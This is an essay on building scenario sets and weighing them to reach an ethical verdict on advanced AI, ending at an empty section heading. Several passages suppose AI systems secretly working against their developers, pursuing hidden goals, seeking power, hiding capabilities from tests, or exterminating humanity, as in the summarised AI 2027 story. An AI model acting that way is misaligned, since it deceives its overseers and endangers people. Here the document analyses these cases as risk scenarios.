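# Using scenarios to reach an overall ethical assessment of advanced AI

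## What an overall ethical assessment of advanced AI is, and what scenarios add to it

An overall ethical assessment of advanced AI is a judgement, taking all moral considerations together, of whether developing such AI in a given way and at a given pace is right or wrong. "Advanced AI" means systems that match or exceed skilled humans across most intellectual work, up to superintelligence, which would far outperform every human in most professions. Today's frontier systems count as steps towards it. Because most of the effects of advanced AI lie ahead, nobody can assess it from the record alone. Any assessment also has to draw on scenarios, which are descriptions of how the future could unfold.

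An assessor who works with scenarios builds several, decides how much weight to give each, judges how good or bad each would be, and compares the available courses of action across all of them. The methods for doing this come from two fields that have little contact. Ethicists of technology have developed ways to find moral problems in imagined futures, and decision analysts have developed ways to rank choices whose outcomes are uncertain.

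### Issue-by-issue reviews and model tests

Most writing on AI ethics proceeds issue by issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, for example, sets out the positions in separate debates about privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, employment and several other topics. It notes that the "ethics of" anything tends to deal with the problems of the thing and neglect its merits, and it tries to correct for this. It also objects to framing the whole subject as risk, because some moral considerations do not concern consequences, people disagree about how to evaluate the consequences, and some of the harm has already happened. An overall assessment has to take all of this into account. It also has to weigh a loss of privacy against a gain in medicine when the same decision brings both, which a review need not do.

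Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote what may be the largest review of this kind, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They examine AI agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, and sort the moral questions into 16 clusters, including safety, persuasion and the environment. They make recommendations for researchers, developers, policymakers and the public, but do not judge whether building such assistants is right on balance.

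Testing a single model is narrower still. Before a release, developers check whether a model can, for instance, break into computer systems or help to build weapons. Testers also use the word "scenario", but they mean a prompt or a set-up in which they place the system. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, encountered both meanings when they searched a decade of computing literature for work on possible futures. After reading the abstracts, they excluded 436 of 555 records, 183 of them because they were not about building scenarios of the future. Many of the 183 described conditions that a self-driving car might meet in a test.

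A test result can inform an overall assessment but cannot replace one. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish evaluation of the agent, of its interaction with users and of the wider social system, and they find that existing methods concentrate on the model. Some harms appear only at the level of society, so no test of one assistant with one user would reveal them. For example, if every assistant faithfully serves its own user, together they may still leave everyone worse off, because each gains by refusing to cooperate.

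Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, also objects to the tests themselves, because no finite number of them covers everything a model will meet in use, and a capable enough model may hide what it can do. His point about accumulation matters even if the tests work perfectly. Someone who accepts a 2% chance of human extinction for the sake of one new model will presumably accept it for the next model, and for every competitor's models. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49%. An overall assessment judges the policy of making such releases, which in this example is more likely than not to end in extinction even though each release passed.

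### Four things to settle first

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that asked experts to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, and then to divide 100 percentage points among five possible long-run impacts on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Across all respondents, "on balance good" received 28% and "on balance bad" 13%. These figures record expectations and are hard to use as a moral judgement, because the question specifies no choice that anyone could make and no alternative against which the impact would be good or bad. It specifies that humanity's interests count, but leaves open whether humanity includes people not yet born and how long "the long run" is. An answer that can guide a choice must specify the options, the baseline, the beings whose interests count, and the time span.

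An option is something someone can choose, such as fast development, slow development under licence, or a moratorium. "Advanced AI" is not an option, and much argument about it goes wrong because the people arguing have different options in mind. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) separates the question of whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence from that of what builders would owe the systems they create. Fully answering the second question would not settle the first. Timing adds more options. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, want a treaty of unlimited duration against it, but they also seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay, so a list with only "build" and "never build" leaves out their position.

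The baseline is the future against which an option is compared, usually what would happen without it. Häggström's paper begins with a taxi approaching a bridge that is opening. The driver proposes to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. If the passengers refuse, they arrive slightly late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects a similar comparison, with Russian roulette, and compares humanity to a heart patient instead. The patient may die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill him. Bostrom argues that humanity is in the same position, since about 170,000 people die every day and other dangers to the species will probably grow.

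Invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let a project carry a 5% chance of killing everyone.

- If humanity would otherwise be safe, the project adds five percentage points of risk, and the question is what benefit could possibly justify that.
- If humanity otherwise faces an 8% risk from other causes, and a successful project would cut that to 1%, the total risk with the project is 5% plus 1% of the remaining 95%, or just under 6%. The project now lowers the risk, and the question becomes which of two dangerous paths to take, and when.
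- If a rival would complete an equally dangerous project in any case, holding back leaves the risk where it was. What matters then is whether this developer would take more care than the rival.

The project is the same in all three cases. People who want to build AI have an obvious motive to choose a baseline in which a rival builds it, and people who want to stop have a motive to choose a safe one, so assessors should justify their choice of baseline. Häggström grants that a new model might do far more good than saving five minutes in a taxi. But his analogy still starts from a different baseline than Bostrom's, because his passengers are healthy and Bostrom's patient is sick.

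The size of a harm can change by orders of magnitude depending on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view also counts the good or bad of possible future lives that depend on the choice. Häggström works through a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. Including the 10 quadrillion future people whom Bostrom once gave as a conservative estimate raises it to 10 billion. Häggström is wary of letting a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous number decide the matter, and he prefers to base his argument on people now living. The question of whose interests count also arises for animals, and for AI systems if some turn out to have interests.

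The choice of time span can determine an assessment's verdict without anyone noticing. If an assessor of a ten-year pause in AI development counts only effects within those ten years, they will include every medical advance the pause delays but none of the later accidents it prevents. Over a century, they would count both, though with far less certainty. No time span is neutral, but trying several at least shows whether the verdict changes.

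### Scenarios, forecasts and the parts of a choice

There are so many definitions of "scenario" that *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) combines parts of existing ones instead of adding a new one. The definitions largely agree that a scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future could unfold. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2023), also requires that it be plausible, and stresses that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. Internal consistency rules out, for example, a story in which all countries enforce a ban on large training runs while AI improves every year through larger training runs, but it rules out little else. By itself, a scenario describes a possible future without indicating how likely it is.

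A forecast is a claim about how likely something is. In the survey just described, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. These forecasts include almost no description of what the world would look like. A scenario of the two-year case would have to describe who controls the systems, what governments manage to do in so short a time, and what happens to people who can no longer earn money from their work. Someone may later assign the 10% probability to that scenario, but that is a separate judgment, which can be wrong even if the scenario is a good one. The term "scenario" is not always used this way. Barnett and colleagues cite a typology that includes "predictive" scenarios about what will happen, "explorative" ones about what can happen, and "normative"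 ones about how to reach a target.

Decision analysts divide a choice into parts, and scenarios are easier to use if one knows which part each of them describes. A state of the world is a way things might be that the chooser does not control, such as how hard it is to make AI systems safe. An outcome is what an option leads to in a given state. With two options and two states there are four outcomes:

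| | Safety is easy to achieve | Safety is hard to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast development** | Benefits arrive early, with few accidents | Developers release powerful systems that nobody can control |
| **Slow development under licence** | The same benefits arrive years later | Regulators find the danger before release, if the licensing works |

"A world with uncontrolled superintelligence" is one cell of this table. It is not an option, because hardly anyone would choose it under that description, and it is not a state, because it comes about partly through a choice. The distinction matters when someone draws up a scenario set (the group of scenarios on which one assessment rests) that includes "careful regulation" and "reckless race". Each of these scenarios already contains the decision that the assessor is supposed to evaluate. The careful scenario will look better, but this shows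 only that care is better than recklessness. To learn whether regulation is the right choice, the assessor has to consider how it would turn out in the unfavourable states too, and do the same for the alternative.

The same event can be a state of the world for one decision-maker and an option for another. Whether a competitor pauses is a state for a single company, but an option for governments negotiating a treaty. States also need careful wording, because the pace of development affects whether researchers have solved the safety problem by release, but not how hard the problem is.

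### What people have used scenarios for

An ethical assessment can use scenarios to find moral issues, to supply outcomes for valuation, and to stress-test a choice. Stress-testing has the longest history of the three. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, working for the US military at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, began to describe possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them. At about the same time, Gaston Berger was developing scenarios of desirable futures in France to guide public policy. Pierre Wack brought the practice into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell from 1971. The 1973 oil shock caught most long-range forecasters unprepared and made the method fashionable, and by 1983 one survey of large organisations found that 68% used it.

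Shell's planners wrote scenarios about the part of the world that the company did not control, so their scenarios mostly described states of the world. They then asked how a proposed strategy would fare in each. A policy on AI can be tested the same way. For example, a licensing law may work well if three companies lead the field, but fail if anyone can obtain and run capable models. However, the evidence that scenario planning improves decisions is thin and largely anecdotal, and most of it comes from Shell.

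The search for moral issues grew out of technology assessment, which began in the United States in the 1960s as the study of the wider consequences of new technologies, such as supersonic transport and genetic screening. Several parliaments set up offices for it. Critics soon objected that assessors tended to choose which costs and benefits to include in ways that suited the technology's promoters. In 1980, David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but do not know its effects, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change easily. Ethicists have since developed methods for raising moral questions early, including techno-moral scenarios, which describe how a technology and people's moral views change each other.

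Many computing researchers have taken up this use. Of the 59 papers that Barnett and colleagues included in their review, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. The reviewers sorted all 59 by purpose. In 22 papers, the purpose was to learn what stakeholders need and value; in 12, to help marginalised groups imagine technological futures; in 10, to provoke ethical reflection; in another 10, to anticipate threats; and in 5, to explore how people perceive novel technologies. None of the five categories was for reaching an overall verdict on a technology.

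In work closer to decision analysis, scenarios supply the outcomes to be valued. People can judge a described future by how long its inhabitants live, whether they govern themselves, and who has been left out, but nobody can say how good "AI" is. Bostrom compares futures by the length and quality of the lives of people now alive, and Häggström compares them by expected deaths. In either case, the description determines what there is to value, so readers scoring a scenario that omits political freedom will not take that freedom into account.

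### No standard procedure for an overall verdict

Nobody appears to have established a standard procedure for reaching an overall ethical verdict on advanced AI. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, cites a 2018 count of 35 ethics methods for research and innovation and reports that none has become dominant. Most of these methods help people raise and discuss issues but don't go on to weigh them against one another.

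The works that do reach a verdict base it on a narrow selection of moral considerations. Bostrom models when to launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive today, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He writes that a comprehensive evaluation "remains out of reach", and he warns in the note that opens the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best timing all things considered depends on important factors the analysis leaves out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer too convenient, since policymakers may act on the conclusion and forget the condition. He also complains that the model ignores future generations, most of people's preferences, and their consent.

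Häggström's verdict that the leading companies' rush ahead is unacceptable also has a narrow base. It rests on a risk of extinction that he puts in double-digit percentages and on the absence of democratic consent. He deliberately sets aside more ordinary harms and declines to say how large a benefit would justify such a risk. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand would need a different argument. The two men's conclusions are therefore less directly opposed than they look. Much of the difference comes from their choice of baseline and whose interests they count, and only part from disagreement about what AI will do.

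An assessor who wants a broader verdict therefore has to combine the methods of both fields, in roughly this order:

1. Fix the options, the baseline, the beings whose interests count and the time span.
2. Build a set of scenarios that covers the states of the world that matter.
3. Look for the moral issues inside each scenario.
4. Decide which scenarios deserve to be taken seriously.
5. Give each a weight, usually a probability, or explain why nobody can.
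6. Judge how good or bad each scenario would be.
7. Compare the options across the scenarios with a stated decision rule, such as highest expected value or best worst case.
8. Check the leading option against moral limits that a sum leaves out, such as rights and consent.
9. Look for errors, vary the assumptions, and go back to whichever step the verdict turns out to depend on.

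## Building the set of scenarios

After fixing the options, the baseline, the beings whose interests count and the time span, an assessor needs a set of scenarios. Several sets about advanced AI already exist, and borrowing one would save months of work. But people built them to test government policies, plan corporate strategy or start a public conversation, and a set that works well for one of those purposes can still distort an ethical assessment. How a set is built largely determines which futures it leaves out, so the method matters even to an assessor who borrows one.

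### Varying one or two things

The simplest set varies one thing. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, vary the speed of technical progress. Writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, they describe four classes of future:

- **Progress stalls.** In 2030 AI systems can do roughly what they could in late 2025. They quickly finish tasks that would take a person hours, but they are unreliable and need a lot of help.
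- **Progress slows.** They handle clearly defined tasks that would take a person hours or days.
- **Progress continues.** They carry out many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, though they still struggle to learn as they go.
- **Progress accelerates.** They match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks and pursue broad strategic goals on their own.

Each class has two variants. Accelerated progress, for example, has one with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one with superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed experts, mapped the drivers of progress and extended past trends to 2030. They concluded that the evidence they had gathered up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four classes, and they assigned no probabilities. The OECD's web page for *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* lists the scenarios as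 a contribution to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

The scenarios in this set differ only in what AI systems can do, so they hardly overlap and cover nearly every possibility. But they describe nothing else. The description of "progress continues" omits who owns the systems, who loses their job and who governs, so someone asked how good or bad that scenario would be has almost nothing to judge.

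To include social factors, planners often build scenarios by crossing two uncertainties. They list the forces that will shape the future, rank them by importance and by uncertainty, and pick two that rank high on both. They give each one two extreme values, and the four combinations become four scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses the advance of AI with the development of talent, to help companies plan their strategy and investment up to 2030. In one scenario, "Supercharged Progress", AI makes exponential gains and people are widely prepared to work with it, while another combines the same gains with an unprepared workforce.

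Four such scenarios are easy to remember, but the choice of axes determines which moral questions can come up. The Forum's two axes do not distinguish a world where people control AI from one where they have lost control, or a democracy from a dictatorship. Workforce readiness, one of the axes, is also partly a result of policy choices, so anyone using the scenarios to judge a training policy will find that half of them already assume it succeeded.

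### Morphological analysis

Planners who want to vary more than two things can use morphological analysis. They list the dimensions along which futures differ, give each dimension a few possible values, and treat every combination of one value per dimension as a candidate scenario. Then they discard combinations that contain incompatible values. The number of combinations grows very fast as dimensions are added, but checking them stays manageable because planners check pairs of values instead of whole combinations.

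Suppose there are five dimensions with four values each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. The analyst has only 160 pairs of values to check, because five dimensions form 10 pairs of dimensions, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. Striking out one pair of values removes all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations that contain it, since the other three dimensions can still take any value.

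*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) defines four suitable dimensions with four values each: how capable AI becomes, how fast it takes off, how competitive its development is, and who builds the first advanced system. An assessor might add a fifth for who gains from it: nearly everyone, most people in rich countries, a small elite, or nobody. The five dimensions give 1,024 combinations, but some values conflict. In the paper's survey, "low" capability means AI hardly better than that of 2022, while a "fast" take-off means that human-level AI improves itself to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. These two values contradict each other, and excluding the combinations that contain both leaves 960. A lone developer building the first advanced system is also hard to reconcile with an arms race in which governments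 take control of research. Of the 64 combinations with that pair, four are already excluded, so removing the rest leaves 900.

The lone developer is a doubtful case, however, because someone working alone could make a discovery in the middle of an arms race, even if that is unlikely. An analyst who strikes out pairs because they seem unlikely is making a forecast instead of testing for consistency. Unlikely futures with terrible consequences are also the most important ones for an ethical assessment to keep. Striking out a pair because it is undesirable would be worse still, since the analyst would be removing bad futures before judging them.

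Checking pairs can also miss contradictions that involve three values. For example, a scenario might combine a best AI system that anyone can download for free, a country with no access to that system, and an ordinary internet connection in that country. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. The analyst still has to read each remaining combination as a whole story.

The UK Government Office for Science developed the scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in 2023, with more than 70 experts, to help policymakers explore what AI might bring by 2030. It chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and the experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The other eight had also passed the checks, so the final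 set doesn't cover every future that the office found consistent.

Three years later, the Government Office for Science rewrote every scenario for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The new set separates job losses from adoption, which makes six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. In "Slow Burn", progress slows, organisations use AI cautiously, and job losses stay within certain roles. "Open Frontier" has the same level of capability, but freely available models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, which spreads both economic opportunity and malicious use. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could do. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in "Transformation Economy", AI displaces large numbers of workers and the profits mostly go abroad. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms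 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and makes decades of scientific progress in a few years, but it also has hidden goals and controls critical systems.

These pairs help an ethical assessment by showing that the same technology can lead to very different lives. The office also kept UK government policy out of the scenarios so that departments could test policies against them. The scenarios still include choices by other governments, such as the arms race between the United States and China that pushes safety aside in "Take-Off". The set would therefore not suit an assessment of a treaty between those two powers.

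*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, also contains five scenarios, which range from a new "AI winter" (a collapse in progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion. The Centre combined morphological analysis and rounds of expert consultation with its own judgement, and does not present the process as replicable. Most scenario building works in much the same way, with a systematic method producing a long list of possibilities and people choosing from it by subjective judgement.

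### Kilian and colleagues' survey

Kilian and colleagues, working in the US intelligence community, tried to rely more on data to choose scenarios. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, including how capable it is, how fast it takes off, when it arrives and how widely it spreads. Three concern race dynamics and the main risks, and five concern control, such as international governance and techniques for making AI safe. Each dimension has three or four possible values, giving 15,116,544 combinations.

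The team then asked researchers, risk analysts, and staff at AI companies including DeepMind and OpenAI to rate every value separately, once for likelihood and once for its impact on society and security. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Likelihood | Impact |
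|---|---|---|
| **Slow take-off** | 33 | 20 |
| **Moderate take-off, uncontrolled** | 55 | 60 |
| **Moderate take-off, competitive** | 55 | 50 |
| **Fast take-off** | 45 | 88 |
| **High-level AI in under 20 years** | 42 | 78 |
| **In 20 to 40 years** | 66 | 59 |
| **In over 40 years** | 43 | 34 |

The experts gave a fast take-off the highest impact rating, followed by an AI arms race (86) and AI systems that seek influence (84). They also thought influence-seeking fairly likely (65). Kilian and colleagues interpret the low likelihood ratings for a fast take-off and for a single developer holding the technology as a shift away from the older view that one system would suddenly surpass its makers. The experts answered in 2022, so their expected arrival times are only of historical interest.

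To turn ratings into scenarios, the team paired up the values, averaged the two ratings in each pair, and had a clustering algorithm sort the pairs into four groups with similar scores. They wrote one future from each group:

- **Balancing Act.** Countries turn inward, AI stays weak for more than 40 years, and cyberattacks are the main danger.
- **Accelerating Change.** Technology giants grow more powerful than states, and AI changes society faster than institutions can manage.
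- **Shadow Intelligent Networks.** General intelligence emerges from many limited systems that communicate with one another.
- **Emergence.** An Asian state in an arms race achieves a fast take-off within 20 years, and the resulting AI seeks power.

The ratings are more useful than the way the team combined them. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 51 and a competitive take-off 55, so the team gave the pair 53. But two things cannot be more likely together than the less likely one is alone, so the figure could be at most 51, and it would be about 28 if the two were independent. The ratings are also not probabilities, since those for the three arrival times add up to 151. Values ended up in the same group because experts had given them similar scores, which does not mean that they would occur together. This may be why *Accelerating Change* combines fierce geopolitical competition with fairly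 good safety standards, a combination that the paper calls less intuitive.

It is also unclear how much the consistency check ruled out. The paper reports that 1,120 pairs passed it, but the 14 dimensions have 46 values in total (the text gives 47), which form only 981 pairs across different dimensions. The appendix also defines three superintelligence scenarios, and counting them as a fifteenth dimension brings the total to 1,119, one short of the reported number. If the figure was reached this way, the check removed almost nothing except pairs within the same dimension, and did little to narrow the 15 million combinations.

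The impact ratings measured consequences for security and stability, so an ethical assessor should not treat them as value scores either. International cooperation on AI received 13, one of the lowest ratings, but it might do enormous good that the scale did not measure.

### Trees of events

A combination of values has no order in time. An event tree does. The analyst starts with an event, asks what could happen next, and repeats the question on every branch. Suppose that a company's new AI system is secretly working against its developers. Do they notice? If they notice, do they stop using it? If they stop, do their rivals stop too? Three yes-or-no questions could have eight combinations of answers, but this tree has only four ends, because nobody can stop on account of a problem they have not noticed:

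1. The developers do not notice.
2. They notice and carry on.
3. They stop, but their rivals carry on.
4. Everyone stops.

The outcomes at the ends of a well-made scenario tree don't overlap or leave gaps, so exactly one of them must happen. The tree also shows where someone could still change the outcome. But the analyst has to know which questions to ask and in what order, and the tree leaves out any development that nobody thought of.

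A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett built one in 2017 for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces step-by-step paths from hazard to harm for six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each path is a single branch of a tree and always ends in harm. To use one in an ethical assessment, an assessor would have to add the points where harm could be avoided because someone detects the problem, a defence works, or the attacker gives up.

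### One detailed story

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which, in contrast to the 15 million combinations, tells one story in great detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research, while China steals the company's technology and tries to catch up. In late 2027 the company finds evidence that its most capable system is working against it, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using the system.

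The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and a few years later AI systems exterminate humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts the system and builds successors that people can understand and control. Humanity survives and prospers, although a handful of people hold enormous power for a time. The authors wrote the story one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, and added the slowdown branch afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome. They meant the main story as a concrete best guess about the future and did not intend the slowdown ending as a recommendation.

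The strength of this method is that the authors have to answer questions that a shorter scenario can avoid, such as how the company would discover the problem, who would sit on the committee, and what China would do in the meantime. Because the story has dates, readers can also check it against events. But its structure is lopsided for an ethical assessment. The story branches on a choice, so its two endings compare two options in a single state of the world, in which the AI is dangerous, the developers can detect the danger, and extra time allows them to fix it. Slowing down looks excellent in that state. The story does not show how slowing down would turn out if the AI were safe, or if the problem were impossible to solve in the time available.

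### Working back from an ending, and playing it out

All the methods so far except the fault tree begin in the present. Backcasting begins with a future that someone wants and asks what would have to happen to bring it about. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) offers a menu of possible endings, twelve in all. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises them. In five, humans live alongside a superintelligence:

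- They coexist peacefully under property rights ("Libertarian Utopia").
- The AI openly runs society, and most people approve ("Benevolent Dictator").
- It secretly looks after human happiness ("Protector God").
- It does little except prevent anyone from building another superintelligence ("Gatekeeper").
- Humans keep it confined and use what it produces, for good or ill ("Enslaved God").

In three of the scenarios, AI gets rid of humanity ("Conquerors"), replaces it so gently that people regard the machines as worthy heirs ("Descendants"), or keeps some humans like animals in a zoo ("Zookeeper"). Four others have no superintelligence. In one, humans, cyborgs and human minds copied into computers live in peace after abolishing property and guaranteeing everyone an income ("Egalitarian Utopia"). In the other three, a surveillance state bans research into superintelligence ("1984"), society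 gives up modern technology ("Reversion"), or humanity destroys itself by means other than AI ("Self-destruction").

Tegmark wrote his list of scenarios to get people thinking about which future they want, and the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) invited readers to vote on them. The scenarios' names make considered judgement harder, since words like "utopia" and "benevolent" sway voters before they read the descriptions.

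After choosing an ending, the analyst works backwards in stages. In the British "Augmented Growth" scenario, for example, allied countries in 2030 share safety standards that keep AI systems mostly secure, though it remains hard to confirm that countries comply. They would need to have agreed on the standards by perhaps 2029. Before that, inspectors would need to know how to test for dangerous behaviour and have the right to enter a company's premises. Backcasting is good at uncovering such preconditions and at adding good futures to a set that has too few, but a set made only in this way would consist entirely of successes.

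In a role-play, participants take the parts of governments, companies and perhaps the AI systems themselves, and nobody decides the ending in advance. A facilitator describes the situation, the players announce what they will do, and the facilitator works out the consequences and begins the next round. Avin (2024) considers participatory methods such as workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools for exploring the future of AI, provided they are realistic, bring different fields together and draw on data. Writing the story in *AI 2027* involved about 25 such exercises.

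Role-play can reveal moves that a single author would not think of, because each player is looking for an advantage over the others. A player representing a company may agree to a pause and then quietly continue the company's research. But the result depends on who plays and how the facilitator judges each move. If players lose control of AI in 15 of 20 games, this is evidence about the players and the rules, and should not enter an assessment as a 75% probability. The transcripts are useful as raw material for scenarios, which can then be organized using other methods.

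### What an ethical verdict requires of the set

Reaching an overall ethical verdict involves adding up the scenarios, so gaps and overlaps in the set cause errors in the result. A planner testing a policy can use almost any collection of challenging futures, because finding one where the policy fails is informative even if the collection is incomplete. A set used for an ethical verdict has to meet four requirements.

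**The scenarios must be mutually exclusive.** If one future can match two scenarios, the assessor counts its benefits and harms twice. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios are "not mutually exclusive", and that the real future will contain elements of each and may move from one to another. This overlap does no harm in a policy workshop, but it prevents an assessor from dividing 100% of the probability among the scenarios. One remedy is to define each scenario by the situation on a particular date, so that a future that moves from one scenario to another is counted only once.

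**The set needs a "none of these" member.** Without one, the assessor must divide all the weight among the futures that somebody has written down. If each of Kilian and colleagues' four futures stands for one exact combination of values, they cover four combinations out of more than 15 million. The British office added "Augmented Growth" in 2026 because its earlier set had nothing like it. Nobody can describe the residual member in detail, but the assessor can give it a weight and check whether the verdict would change if the unknown futures turned out to be very good or very bad.

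The set needs both good and bad futures, because a set of only bad ones would make any moratorium look wise, and a set of only good ones would make any delay look cruel. Researchers who study risk tend to produce bad ones. Even the mildest of Kilian and colleagues' futures has outbreaks of conflict and increasingly complex cyberattacks. The good futures must also be good in different ways. Rapid medical progress and good self-government, for example, are separate achievements, and an option may promote one at the expense of the other.

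**The set needs futures without a breakthrough.** Many of the harms and benefits of an option depend on AI becoming very powerful. If progress is going to stall, a ban on building superintelligence prevents nothing, and the surveillance needed to enforce it does harm without any benefit. A government that neglects schools and hospitals because it expects AI to transform them would also do badly. Tegmark's list has four futures without superintelligence, but Conn does not attribute any of them to the technology proving too difficult. Even the lowest capability score in the British set represents AI substantially better than that of 2026. Hobbs and colleagues do include a plateau, but AI has improved since they gathered their evidence, so a stall would now begin from a higher level.

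| | Members exclude one another | "None of these" | Good and bad futures | No breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tegmark's twelve** | No: over the centuries, one could follow another | Missing | Yes | Partly: four lack superintelligence, but none describes a technical stall |
| **Kilian and colleagues** | Yes, if each is one exact combination | Missing | No: even the mildest is troubled | Yes |
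| **Government Office for Science** | No, by its own account | Missing | Yes | Partly: progress slows but never stalls |
| **Hobbs and colleagues** | Nearly | Missing, but little is left over | Cannot tell: capabilities only | Yes |
| ***AI 2027*** | Yes | Missing | One of each | No |

None of the five sets meets all four requirements, and none was meant to. An assessor can do better with a short tree. The first question is whether, by 2045, AI systems match skilled humans across most intellectual work. If they do, the next is whether humans can still correct them or shut them down, and the answer leads to a further question about how people are faring. The result is a set of six:

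1. AI has not reached that level.
2. It has, humans control it, and most people share in the gains.
3. It has, humans control it, and a small group keeps most of the power and wealth.
4. It has, humans have lost control, and most people live well.
5. It has, humans have lost control, and most people are dead or far worse off.
6. None of these.

The last scenario is needed even though the questions seem to cover everything. Humans might control AI in some countries and not in others, or most of the gains might go to AI systems with interests of their own. In either case, the questions would have no clear answer. Because the six scenarios are outcomes, the assessor must consider all of them separately for each option. The first scenario will probably get more weight under a moratorium than under fast development.

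Each member of the set still needs at least one detailed story, because a one-line description is not enough to judge what people's lives would be like. But the story is only one example of that member. Number 5, for instance, includes the race ending of *AI 2027*, but also slow declines in which nobody dies suddenly and people gradually lose their income, their influence and finally their safety. An assessor who thinks only of the race ending may give number 5 too little weight because that story seems far-fetched, or may overlook options that would prevent a slow decline but not the race ending.

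## Finding the ethical issues inside each scenario

The morally important parts of a scenario may not stand out, and some may be missing. In the second of the six scenarios, AI systems match skilled humans, people control the systems, and most people share in the gains. Someone who scored that future only on income and life expectancy would probably rate it highly, but they would give the same rating to a version in which hardly anyone over forty feels needed, teenagers take every quarrel to a machine, and no official ever explains a decision in person. An assessor therefore has to search a scenario for moral issues before judging how good or bad it is.

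### Hard and soft impacts

Ethicists of technology call effects such as injuries and pollution "hard" impacts, and changes to people's roles, norms and identities "soft" ones. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra writes in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* that engineers and policymakers treat an impact as hard only when they can quantify it, nobody disputes that it is a harm, and the technology causes it directly. A poisonous leak from a factory meets all three conditions. If social media makes friendships shallower, that effect meets none, because friendship is hard to measure, people disagree about whether the new kind is worse, and users partly bring the change about themselves. No company or ministry has to answer for effects like this, so Swierstra calls them "orphan impacts".

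Many impacts are hard in one respect and soft in another. Scientists may be able to calculate the chance that a genetically modified organism will spread in the wild, while people still disagree about whether it would matter if it did. The boundary also changes over time. People once saw "unnatural" as a clear objection to a product and paid little attention to sustainability, but today engineers take sustainability seriously and dismiss "unnatural". Swierstra considers the distinction largely rhetorical, since powerful people use it to decide which complaints they will answer, so a soft impact is not necessarily a minor one.

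A count of deaths and income misses soft impacts partly because they are difficult to measure, but there is a deeper reason too. With a hard impact, everyone already agrees that it is bad, and what remains is to find out how likely and how large it is. With a soft impact, the technology may change the standards by which people judge it. Swierstra's example is contraception. By the dominant standards of the 1950s, the pill looked suspect, because it let women ignore the rules of chastity without an unplanned pregnancy exposing them. The pessimists were right that women would break away from those rules. But the pill also helped to produce today's sexual morality, by which many people consider that a gain. (Whether to judge by today's standards or tomorrow's is a question for the valuation step.)

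Soft impacts will probably make up a large part of what advanced AI does to people. Swierstra gives two reasons why they have become more prominent in general. The first is that people in rich societies worry less about food and safety and more about friendship, recognition and self-development. The second is that technologies have become "intimate", meaning they work inside our bodies, come between us and other people, or behave like us. An AI system that advises and consoles people and replaces their colleagues is intimate in most of these ways.

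### Techno-moral scenarios

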